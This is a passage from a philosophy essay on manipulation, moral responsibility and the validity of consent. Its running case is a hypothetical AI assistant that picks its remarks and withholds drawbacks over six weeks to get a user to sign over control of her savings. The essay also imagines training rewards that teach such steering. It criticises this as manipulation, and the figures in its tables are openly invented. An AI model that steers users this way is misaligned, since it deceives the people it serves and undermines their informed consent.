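On this account, the source of Ernie's action is the goddess Diana. If she had wanted him to do something else, she would have made a different zygote, and he would have done that instead. Her decision also has a more stable connection with his action than his own decision does. Suppose Ernie has decided to steal something, but just before the theft his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets to steal. Ernie couldn't have allowed for the message when he made his decision, but Diana would have foreseen it and designed him differently. In an ordinary deterministic world, no one else's decision has this connection with a person's action, so the source of the action is the person's own decision.

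Lena's assistant resembles Diana in an important way, because it chooses what to do based on the outcome it aims for. If it had aimed to make Lena refuse, it would have talked about hidden risks and the satisfaction of knowing where one's money is, and it would have kept adapting until she refused. A storm can also change someone's mind, but it has no aim, and it doesn't try something else if the person's mind stays the same.

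We can see how far the resemblance goes by imagining Lena's six weeks run 100 times, with small differences in her work, her mood and the news. The table gives invented figures for how often she signs when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

| Factor | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's aim | A yes: 85 signatures | A no: 5 signatures |
| Lena's priorities at the start | Control first: 85 signatures | Ease first: 95 signatures |
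| Lena's decision on the last evening | To sign: 99 signatures | To refuse: 0 signatures |

Lena's decision has the strongest connection with her signature. If she decides to refuse, she won't sign, whatever the assistant's goal is. So Lena is the source of the signature on Deery and Nahmias's account. Diana had a stronger connection with Ernie's action than Ernie did because she could foresee even the text from Mars, but the assistant has no such foresight.

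The result changes if we ask where Lena's decision came from. Reversing the assistant's aim changes the number of signatures by 80, while reversing her original priorities changes it by 10. The assistant's aim would therefore predict her decision much better than her original priorities would. This extends the account beyond how Deery and Nahmias use it, but it comes closer to what is troubling about the case. The figures assume a far more persuasive assistant than the chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

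Hannah Tierney and David Glick, as De Marco and Cyr report, object to the account with a case in which a mob boss orders a killing and a hitman chooses when and how to do it. The boss's order has the more stable connection with the death, but the hitman's decisions are the better guide to its details. Neither ranks higher on both counts, so the account doesn't identify a source. The same problem might arise for Lena if her assistant settled whether she signed and she settled when.

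De Marco and Cyr add a case about luck. A beginner in neurosurgery turns a sweet woman called Nelida into a killer on his first attempt, by a fluke. Most of his later patients die, and one who survives becomes obsessed with petting penguins. Almost any small change would have ruined Nelida's operation, so the surgeon's decision is only weakly connected to the murder she commits. On Deery and Nahmias's account, Nelida is therefore the source of the murder, though she seems as innocent as Sally.

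The account implies that Lena's agreement is more her own if the assistant is a poor persuader that happened to succeed. That seems right about how much control the assistant had over her, but it doesn't follow that a clumsy attempt to steer her is less objectionable than a skilful one.

In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias object that determinism does not make Diana's perfect foresight possible. According to De Marco and Cyr, Deery and Nahmias add that a manipulator without such foresight can't have the relevant kind of intention. On that view, no real assistant could manipulate Lena as Diana manipulates Ernie. But De Marco and Cyr reply that perfect prediction is too strong a requirement, because people carry out long-term plans and control one another without it. A con artist, for example, can control his victim without predicting everything the victim will do.

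### When the act isn't the victim's own

Both kinds of reply usually grant that the manipulated person acts and ask whether she is responsible. But Buckareff (2025) argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when the neuroscientists press their button in Pereboom's Case 1, Plum doesn't perform the intentional act of deciding.

The argument depends on the fact that a person's desires can cause a movement without making it intentional. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His desire led him to let go, but he doesn't do it on purpose. In a related case from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist detects what someone intends to do and decides to produce the movement himself. The movement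 fits the person's intention, but the neurophysiologist controls it.

Buckareff thinks Case 1 has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind about White. The neuroscientists know this and intervene in the process to guarantee that it ends in a decision to kill her. To exercise agency, a person must guide the process from intention to result, and here the neuroscientists guide it. Nobody intervenes this way when an ordinary person makes up his mind in a deterministic world, so his decision is still his own act.

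If Buckareff is right, the implant version of Lena hasn't consented, because consenting is something a person does and she hasn't done it. But the implant may not take over that much. Peacocke's neurophysiologist produces the movement himself, whereas the implant makes ease matter more to Lena and leaves her to reason from there. Pereboom's comparison of the button with news of a lost match supports this doubt. Buckareff answers that a person who hears such news is responding to her surroundings, and that no other agent is steering her towards a result it knows will follow.

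Lena's conversations are like the news in that she responds to what she hears, and like the button in that the assistant is steering her. Even so, the assistant's influence doesn't seem direct in Buckareff's sense, because it works only through remarks that she understands and weighs, and it can't guarantee the outcome. The assistant also does nearly all of this steering before it asks her to decide anything. So her signature is her own intentional act, although that leaves open what the signature achieves.

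The manipulator in a direct case doesn't have to be a person. Buckareff says that a device programmed to carry out its designer's intentions would undermine the victim's agency just as the designer's own intervention would. An AI that controlled Lena's implant on a company's behalf would therefore undermine her agency as a team of neuroscientists would.

### What other people think

Most verdicts in this debate come from philosophers who already know the arguments. *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?* (Taylor and Maranges, 2020) reports three experiments in which a substantial number of ordinary participants did not hold people who had been manipulated responsible. In a story about a woman called Sally, 58% of those who read that she had been manipulated disagreed that she was morally responsible, compared with 2.9% of those who read a version without manipulation. The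 difference could be due either to what happened to Sally or to the fact that somebody did it to her.

In a 2012 study, Chandra Sripada used a statistical model to test which of people's beliefs about a manipulated man accounted for their judgment that he was unfree. Beliefs about psychological damage, such as that the man was acting on corrupted information or against his deeper self, explained the judgment better than the belief that he lacked ultimate control over who he was. This favours compatibilists over incompatibilists and suggests that people care about the victim's condition as well as the manipulator's plans.

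Other researchers emphasise the manipulator's plans. Pereboom lists Adam Feltz (2013) among those who make the absence of intentional manipulation a key condition of responsibility. Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015) tested the role of intention by keeping the agent's situation the same and changing how it arose. People blamed the agent less if a third party had deliberately created the situation that constrained him. They also saw the third party as more of a cause, and the agent as less of one, when the situation was set up on purpose, which seems to explain the difference in blame. De Marco and Cyr note, however, that this difference was small, and that nobody in these stories underwent a radical change like Sally's.

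Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, confirmed that people hold manipulated agents less responsible, and ran six more experiments to find out which features of manipulation matter. De Marco and Cyr criticise one comparison between two stories. In the first, somebody drugs a businessman so that he desperately wants to kill, and he does. In the second, a nut falls into his coffee, and he flips the table and kills the person in front of him, because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. The first story has a manipulator and the second doesn't, but the man also acquires a new desire to kill only in the first. Either difference could explain why people judge him differently.

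Together, the experiments suggest that a manipulator's intention affects blame even when the agent's circumstances are the same, though perhaps only modestly. None of them is about consent. To test Lena's case more closely, researchers could give all participants the same transcript, tell half that the assistant chose its remarks to get her signature and the other half that it chose them at random, and ask everyone whether the assistant may now move her money. People who think she is equally responsible in both versions might still answer that question differently for each.

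### Can a system manipulate without meaning to?

It may seem odd to ask what the assistant intended, since it isn't clear that AI systems have intentions. Lena's story also doesn't explain why the assistant looks for remarks that lead to a yes. Perhaps a company told it to get signatures. Or perhaps its developers rewarded it during training whenever users accepted its proposals, hoping to make it helpful, and never noticed that it was learning to steer people. In an innocent variant of the story, the assistant doesn't predict Lena's reactions. It always mentions the latest problem in a user's accounts, and Lena's problems happen to make her tired of managing money.

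The instructed assistant is the easiest case to judge. People at the company intend to get Lena's signature and use the assistant to get it. Whether the assistant has intentions of its own hardly matters, since a forger can deceive someone with a letter, which has none.

With the rewarded assistant, nobody had such an intention. On Robert Noggle's influential account, manipulation is an attempt to trick someone into a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of an ideal. If neither the developers nor the system attempted this, there was no manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, considers this a serious gap in the account. For example, some website software tests several designs and automatically keeps whichever sells most. That design may make it exhausting to cancel a subscription, although the owner only wanted more sales.

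Klenk proposes that an influence is manipulative if the influencer aims for it to be effective and doesn't choose it in order to reveal reasons to the person. He calls this indifference. Manipulation in this sense doesn't require an intention, because a system's function can count as its aim. A recommender system whose function is to keep people watching, and not to show them reasons for watching, would qualify. Klenk treated text-generating systems tuned for influence as a future possibility, but Hackenburg and colleagues have since built one.

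An assistant can be indifferent in this sense and still give good reasons. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them sound arguments for protecting it and wins office. Klenk thinks she manipulates them, since she used good arguments only because they worked. Many people would call this ordinary politics, and he allows that manipulation isn't always wrong. Lena's assistant goes further than the politician by also withholding good arguments when they don't work.

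To detect indifference, Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. In the example with 40 facts, an assistant with that aim might have given Lena a balanced selection. The comparison needs a standard for which reasons a person should hear, and Klenk admits that this part of the account is unfinished. He also sees a risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, which would make the label useless for separating good systems from bad ones.

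The opposing view is that manipulation requires an intention, so a system without intentions can't manipulate anyone. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, points to arguments of this kind by Pepp and colleagues, Moti Gorin and Sven Nyholm. The view has some merit, because calling someone a manipulator usually accuses her of something, and it makes little sense to accuse software. If we extend the word to whatever has a function, the company may also find it convenient to blame its assistant.

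Klenk replies that a person can be manipulated even if nothing manipulated her. On his account, behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, and an injustice doesn't need a culprit with intentions. He gives the example of low underpasses that keep some citizens from reaching a public beach to which they are all entitled, and concludes that the architecture manipulates them. This stretches the word too far. The underpasses are unjust to these people, but they block the road rather than influence what anyone thinks. Applying the account to Lena's case would also require identifying the injustice. If it was only that the assistant manipulated her, the explanation is circular unless a separate account, such as the one based on indifference, explains what was wrong with the assistant's influence.

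Some manipulator-focused views can do without intentions too. According to De Marco and Cyr, Yaffe allows that something can track a person's responses without intending anything. Deery and Nahmias's test works similarly if we replace the assistant's aim with whatever its developers rewarded. Had they rewarded refusals, training would have produced an assistant that talked Lena out of signing. The rewarded assistant's remarks therefore depend on the result they are likely to produce, which is the feature that distinguished a manipulator from a storm. That dependence seems to matter more than whether anyone had the result in mind. One can then call what the assistant does manipulation and accuse the people who built it and could have checked it.

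The assistant that mentions the latest problem lacks this feature. Klenk rightly excludes purely accidental influence, since this assistant would say the same things even if they made Lena more determined to keep control. She may still be as badly informed as in the original story, and she would have good reason to reconsider if she learned what she hadn't heard. Her transcript might not show which kind of assistant she had. One could find out by testing it with other users, including some who become more protective of their money when they hear about problems. An assistant that seeks agreement would change the subject with those users, while this one would keep mentioning the latest problem. But if the company notices that this habit brings in signatures and keeps it for that reason, its influence on the next customer will no longer be purely accidental.

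## Can consent fail even when the person is responsible for giving it?

Suppose a man's bank warns him twice that a caller is a con artist, and he sends the caller his family's savings anyway. His wife can fairly blame him, since nobody forced him and he ignored the warnings. But the con artist has no right to the money. Philosophers of free will have mostly argued about whether people like this man deserve blame. The question of whether Lena's assistant may move her savings is more like the question of whether the con artist may keep the money.

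### From blame to permission

In a 2017 article on the zygote case, summarised by De Marco and Cyr, Fischer suggests that people mistake a manipulated agent's lack of autonomy for a lack of responsibility. He explains the difference in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010). He thinks an autonomous person must be responsible but must also be guided from within, which he admits is a metaphor and hard to make precise. His example is weakness of will. Someone who does what she thinks she shouldn't is still responsible for it, but she may not be acting autonomously.

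Fischer also thinks philosophers have drifted from one notion to the other. Frankfurt set out to explain responsibility but later wrote about a person's true self, a shift Fischer calls "mission creep". If he is right, Frankfurt's conditions could be enough to decide whether Lena is responsible for signing but too weak to decide whether her agreement is her own.

Calling manipulated people responsible would then settle little about whether their consent is valid. Fischer first imagines that a couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie in the ordinary way in a deterministic world. He argues that replacing this start with one planned by a designer, Diana, makes no difference to Ernie's responsibility for what he does thirty years later. But suppose Diana created Ernie so that he would offer her his house at thirty, and he does. He may be as responsible for the offer as if nobody had planned it,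 but it is still doubtful that the offer makes it permissible for Diana to move in.

A loss of autonomy in Fischer's sense doesn't always invalidate consent, though. A man who has resolved to save money may buy an expensive watch against his better judgement. He is responsible for the purchase and perhaps not fully autonomous, yet his consent to the sale is still valid. We need to know which losses of autonomy invalidate consent, and those caused by weakness of will don't seem to.

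It also matters whether autonomy requires responsibility, as Fischer believes. If it does, and if Pereboom's arguments show that nobody is responsible in Fischer's sense, then nobody is autonomous, and anyone who bases consent on autonomy would have to conclude that nobody validly consents. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, avoids this result. He thinks consent matters because autonomy is valuable, but he separates this kind of autonomy from free will and responsibility. For all we know at the outset, he says, people could live autonomous lives even if free will is an illusion. Someone could also be fully responsible for choosing a less autonomous life, for example by joining a cult and following its leader's every instruction.

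### The last word

For Enoch, an autonomous life is one a person shapes for herself, at least to a considerable extent. She couldn't do this without the power to consent. If nobody needed her permission to use her belongings, or if her permission made no difference, she wouldn't really own anything, and she would have much less control over how her life went.

He distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has non-alienation if her own values or deep commitments determine what happens. These usually go together, but they can conflict. If a friend hides a weak-willed smoker's cigarettes, the smoker may live more in line with what he cares about, but he has lost his say in the matter. Similarly, a government might impose a policy that fits my principles without ever asking me.

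Lena made the final decision. Nobody else could sign for her, she could have refused, and she can still cancel. She had no say in what the assistant told her or when it made its request, but if sovereignty over a decision required control over everything that led up to it, hardly anyone would be sovereign over anything. Enoch suspects that a concern for sovereignty alone is somewhat superficial, although he also considers sovereignty very important, especially in politics.

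It is less clear whether she lives by her deep commitments, which Enoch describes as fairly stable values that structure a person's life. Six weeks ago, Lena's commitment to controlling her money fitted that description better than her liking for ease did. If we judge by her present values, the arrangement suits her well, and Frankfurt would require nothing more.

Enoch does ask for more. He describes a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She wants to do this, wants to want it, and feels no conflict at any level. He thinks her lack of conflict only shows how deep her oppression is. The problem can't just be what she prefers, because another woman might go hungry out of pure love in a society where nobody expected it of her. Even a good preference can be less than fully a person's own if somebody used unjust means to improve her. So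 showing that Lena is better off caring less about control would not be enough to justify what the assistant did.

### Which right did the assistant violate?

Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if conditions that violated the person's own rights influenced its formation in the appropriate way. In Aesop's fable, the fox stops wanting the grapes when he finds that he can't reach them. This may be irrational, but nobody has wronged him, so his preference has no defect of this kind. If Aesop had taken away grapes the fox was entitled to, the same change in preference would be less autonomous.

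Consent based on such a preference may lose some of its force. In another example, a woman who once hoped to be a composer has come to prefer philosophy, and she lets you take her musical instruments. If she changed her mind because she learned that she lacked the talent, her permission makes it acceptable for you to take them. If she changed it because someone lied to her about her prospects, her permission may not fully count.

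Most of Enoch's examples come from oppressive societies, but this one needs only a single liar, so the absence of social injustice doesn't clear the assistant. It must still have violated one of Lena's rights, though, and it isn't obvious which. Enoch rules out one answer as circular. We can't say that the assistant wronged Lena by making her preference less autonomous, and then use that wrong to explain why it is less autonomous.

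In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) asks what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong in itself and not just because of its bad effects. She reports that most philosophers think they can answer by describing a non-moral feature of the influence, without appealing to any other wrong. Klenk's idea of indifference to revealing reasons could be such a feature. If so, the assistant wronged Lena by choosing which reasons to give her for their effect on her, and we can say this before deciding whether her new preference is her own. But we would still have to explain why choosing reasons that way is wrong. If the only answer is that it makes her less autonomous, the explanation is circular again.

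The alternative is to look for a separate right that the assistant violated. Lena let it read her accounts to answer her questions, but she never agreed that it could use them to work out what would make her sign. If this was a misuse of her information, the assistant wronged her from the first week, whatever happened to her priorities later.

One could object that this wrong was incidental to her change of mind. Enoch discusses a kidnapping victim held for years in a room with little besides a piano. The victim comes to love playing and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping helped cause this preference, but Enoch thinks the preference is fully autonomous because it was not a response to the injustice as such. The misuse of Lena's information seems more closely connected to her change of mind. The victim would also have come to love the piano if he had stayed in the room willingly.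 But if the assistant had asked Lena for permission to use her accounts to persuade her, she would have been on her guard, and its remarks would probably have had less effect.

Enoch thinks how much autonomy a preference loses depends on how serious the injustice was and how much it contributed to the preference compared with other causes. The misuse of Lena's information was a fairly minor wrong that contributed a lot, so on his account her consent is probably weaker than it looks, but not worthless. He adds that a person can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding how it arose and endorsing it anyway. This resembles Christman's test, but Enoch means something she actually does, and he thinks her motives for endorsing the preference must not have the same defect.

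### Room and resources

In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) doubts that injustice is the right criterion. He imagines a gay man who prides himself on solving his own problems but lives in a severely homophobic society. The man can't end the persecution alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Over the years he comes to value working with them for its own sake. Oppression shaped this preference quite directly, but Pettigrew would hesitate to call the choices he bases on it nonautonomous. That seems right, and it suggests that Enoch's criterion is too broad.

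Pettigrew's second objection is that the criterion may be circular, and that Enoch's own precaution may not prevent this. He describes a society that leads women to be moderately altruistic and men to be moderately self-interested, then offers everyone the kind of role they have learned to want. Neither set of preferences is bad in itself, and both are satisfied. Whether this society oppresses women seems to depend partly on whether their preferences are really their own. But according to Enoch, whether their preferences are their own depends on whether the society oppresses them.

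Lena's assistant does something similar on a small scale, since it encourages a liking for ease and then satisfies it. If we ask only whether she gets what she wants, we find nothing wrong. The complaint about her accounts avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on her satisfaction.

In his own test, on the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew asks how a preference formed and what room and resources that process left for the person's own agency. In his example closest to Lena's case, a patient agrees to an experimental operation that may cure her or kill her. Without it she will be unable to work, and everything around her, from films to school lessons, has taught her that only productive lives are valuable. Nobody threatens her. She may have room to make up her own mind, but she lacks the resources to do it well. Pettigrew suggests that her consent isn't completely effective, and that a surgeon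 who goes ahead will not have acted well.

Lena had better resources than this patient. The assistant was only one of many sources available to her, and she could have called a friend or read about similar arrangements. Still, she may not have discussed her savings with anyone else in those six weeks, and the assistant kept most of the drawbacks from her. She had considerable freedom but rather poor information, which puts her somewhere between the patient and Holt.

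Pettigrew leaves open the cases where the pressure is not social or not unjust, but his explanation seems to apply to them too. Suppose a woman grows up on a remote island where the only books that survived a shipwreck happen to praise productive work. She has no better access to other views than the patient has. If poor resources are enough to weaken consent, her agreement to the operation is just as weak, even though nobody has wronged her. But if her agreement seems more acceptable than the patient's, injustice must matter too. A reasonable position is that poor resources can weaken anyone's consent, and that a person who has been wronged has a further complaint against whoever wronged them.

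### What Lena doesn't know

Many bioethicists think that patients who decide without the relevant information are less autonomous, and that this is why doctors must inform them. James Stacey Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, calls this the Standard View and rejects it. He understands autonomy as self-direction, and thinks a person can direct herself perfectly well while believing something false or not knowing something important.

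Taylor discusses a man who will take a drug for high blood pressure only if it has no sexual side effects. His doctor knows that the drug often causes erectile dysfunction but tells him it has no such effects, so he takes it. Taylor thinks the man was less autonomous because the doctor arranged his beliefs so that he would decide as she wanted, rather than because his belief was false, as one might naturally say. To that extent he was under her control and not directing himself.

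If Taylor is right, the gaps in Lena's knowledge don't in themselves make her signature less autonomous. This helps the assistant's defenders, since nobody decides with complete information. But Taylor also thinks that consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does, so a person can autonomously say yes without giving consent. His explanation of the deceived patient is also a problem for the assistant's defenders. The assistant told no lies and couldn't be certain of the result, but it arranged Lena's beliefs to lead her to a particular decision. If it had picked the same remarks at random, nobody would have had this control over her.

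Philosophers call a fact a deal-breaker if it would have changed someone's choice had they known it. Taylor borrows an example from Dougherty, in which Candace asks Courtney to store a pair of antique skis. Stalin once owned them, and Courtney is unwilling to store anything that belonged to a dictator. In one version Candace knows all this and keeps quiet, while in the other neither woman knows that Stalin owned the skis. Dougherty holds that the validity of Courtney's consent depends on her own attitudes and on what she says, which are the same in both versions. So if her consent fails in the first version, it should also fail in the second, even though Candace is blameless there. This seriously challenges the view that Lena's consent could fail towards the assistant but hold towards somebody else.

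### Three requests

Lena's state of mind can stay the same while the party asking for her permission changes. In the original story, the assistant shapes her reasons and then asks. In a second version, a bank with no connection to the assistant offers her the same service the day before the assistant would have asked, and she signs with the bank for the reasons the assistant gave her. In a third version, an assistant that picks its remarks at random happens to give her the same reasons, and she again signs with the bank.

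The table compares three views about what can weaken her consent, leaving aside any other defect it may have.

| Version | Only her state of mind matters | Any wrong in the history matters | Only the requester's conduct matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shapes her reasons and asks | Same as in the other versions | Weakened | Weakened |
| The assistant shapes her reasons and the bank asks | Same as in the other versions | Weakened | Stands |
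| Nobody shapes her reasons and the bank asks | Same as in the other versions | Stands | Stands |

Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, defends the first view for coercion. According to his Subjective Principle, consent is invalid if the person gives it because she believes, or thinks there is some chance, that she would suffer a penalty for refusing, and that penalty would be illegitimate. He argues that only free consent counts, and that an imaginary penalty can take away someone's freedom as effectively as a real one. If a man with a gun orders you to dance, you are equally coerced whether or not the gun is loaded.

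The principle applies even if the person receiving consent doesn't know that anything is wrong. Suppose a cruel relative convinces Lena, without the bank's knowledge, that the bank will send someone to hurt her if she refuses, and she signs out of fear. Dougherty admits that his principle is hard on recipients who act in good faith. But it seems right here, because the bank should surely return her money when it finds out.

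Enoch takes the second view. He thinks the musician's permission is weaker whether you or someone else lied to her. Not knowing about the lie may affect whether you acted as you should have in taking the instruments, but it doesn't make her permission any stronger.

The third view can draw on David Owens's account of coercion. As Dougherty describes it, the recipient must wrong the person who consents in how he obtains her consent. An everyday example gives some support to a similar view of Lena's case. Suppose your neighbour Max wants your old car, and for weeks he mentions only its faults, all of them real. If you sell it to him and then discover what he was doing, you may well think he should give it back. If you had instead sold it to a stranger at the same price, you would be angry with Max but would hardly expect the stranger to return the car.

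There are at least two good explanations for this difference. One is available even to people who think that only Lena's state of mind matters. In the original version, she doesn't know that the party about to manage her money spent six weeks choosing its remarks to steer her towards a signature. Few people would knowingly give such a system control of their savings. When she signs with the bank, her thoughts are the same, but the party she is signing with didn't do the steering. This explanation is incomplete, because the assistant also left out drawbacks of the arrangement itself, and Lena doesn't know about those in either version.

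The other explanation concerns what consent is for. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, argues that philosophers have focused too much on the person who consents. Consent also serves the person who receives it, who needs a fair chance to avoid doing wrong. If hidden flaws in other people's reasoning could always undo their consent, nobody could safely buy a car or treat a patient. The bank can appeal to this need because it asked openly and had no way to discover how Lena had formed her views, but the assistant can't, because it knew what it had left out and why.

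These explanations work better for mild flaws than for serious ones. Fear of violence undermines Lena's consent so thoroughly that it doesn't matter who caused the fear. A slanted but truthful picture is a smaller defect, and many decisions have defects like it. An innocent bank can reasonably rely on a decision based on such a picture. The party that slanted the picture is in a worse position, because Lena has a complaint against it that she doesn't have against the bank.

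A defender of the assistant might accept all this and still say that Lena's consent is valid. On this view, the assistant wronged her in how it got her permission but does not wrong her again by using it. Once the truth came out, it could apologise and go on moving her money. That seems unacceptable, because an apology would mean little if the assistant kept the benefit of what it was apologising for. It is more plausible that each transfer wrongs her again.

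That doesn't make the assistant as bad as a thief. Dougherty thinks consent can sometimes make an act less wrong without making it permissible, and Lena's sincere yes probably does at least that.

The bank may also owe her something. Renzo describes a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father silently permits it, so that his son won't be a thief. Renzo calls this defective consent because the son doesn't respond to the permission. He thinks such consent removes one wrong but can leave other duties, such as a duty to apologise, compensate or explain. Lena's case is different because she told the bank yes, but a similar idea could apply. The bank may not have wronged her, but once it learns how she came to her decision, it should probably tell her what it has learned and let her leave without a penalty.

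### Overruling a sincere yes

Lena says she would sign again, and telling her that her yes doesn't count may seem disrespectful. Enoch takes this worry seriously in discussing a Mormon woman who is about to become a man's third wife and insists that she knows what she is doing and really wants it. Even if injustice shaped her wishes, he thinks refusing to take her choice seriously would seem to violate her sovereignty.

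He also argues that calling a choice less than fully autonomous need not insult the person who made it. The fault may lie entirely with those who influenced her, and she may still be a fully responsible agent. The defect weakens one of the usual objections to interference, but it is not in itself a reason to interfere. He adds that going along with a choice that oppressors have produced does not always respect the person who makes it.

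Enoch is mainly concerned with outsiders, such as a government deciding whether to intervene. Outsiders who want to respect Lena's sovereignty can leave her alone. The assistant's position differs because acting on her yes means moving her money. If it declines, she keeps her savings and can still decide what to do with them. It can therefore doubt her consent without taking any decision away from her.

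Lena would still be disappointed, because she wants the service. Enoch points out that if the state stopped you from accepting instruments that a musician had freely offered, the musician could complain too. Lena would have a similar complaint if a regulator banned all arrangements of this kind. She has less to complain about if only this assistant must refuse her, since she can still act on her liking for ease by going to the bank or an accountant. On Enoch's view, her permission would be weaker whoever she gave it to. A view on which its strength depends on who requests it is in this way more respectful, because it lets everyone except the party that engineered her reasons take her at her word.

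Outsiders should also be careful because it is often hard to tell whether an injustice shaped somebody's preferences, or how much, which is why Enoch recommends modesty. Lena's brother can't know whether the assistant changed her mind or whether she was just tired of paperwork. The assistant has far less excuse, since it predicted the effect of every remark before making it.

The assistant might defend itself by using those predictions to argue that Lena would have agreed even if she had heard everything. Enoch allows that a preference may still be autonomous if it had a second cause, free of injustice, that would have been enough to produce it. Perhaps a demanding new job would have made Lena value her evenings just as much. The *Flawed Consent* project also mentions philosophers who think that consent a person would have given can sometimes replace actual consent, though it calls this much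 more controversial than tacit consent. Even if they are right, a prediction is a poor substitute for an answer when the person is available. The assistant could tell Lena what it left out, explain why, and ask her again.
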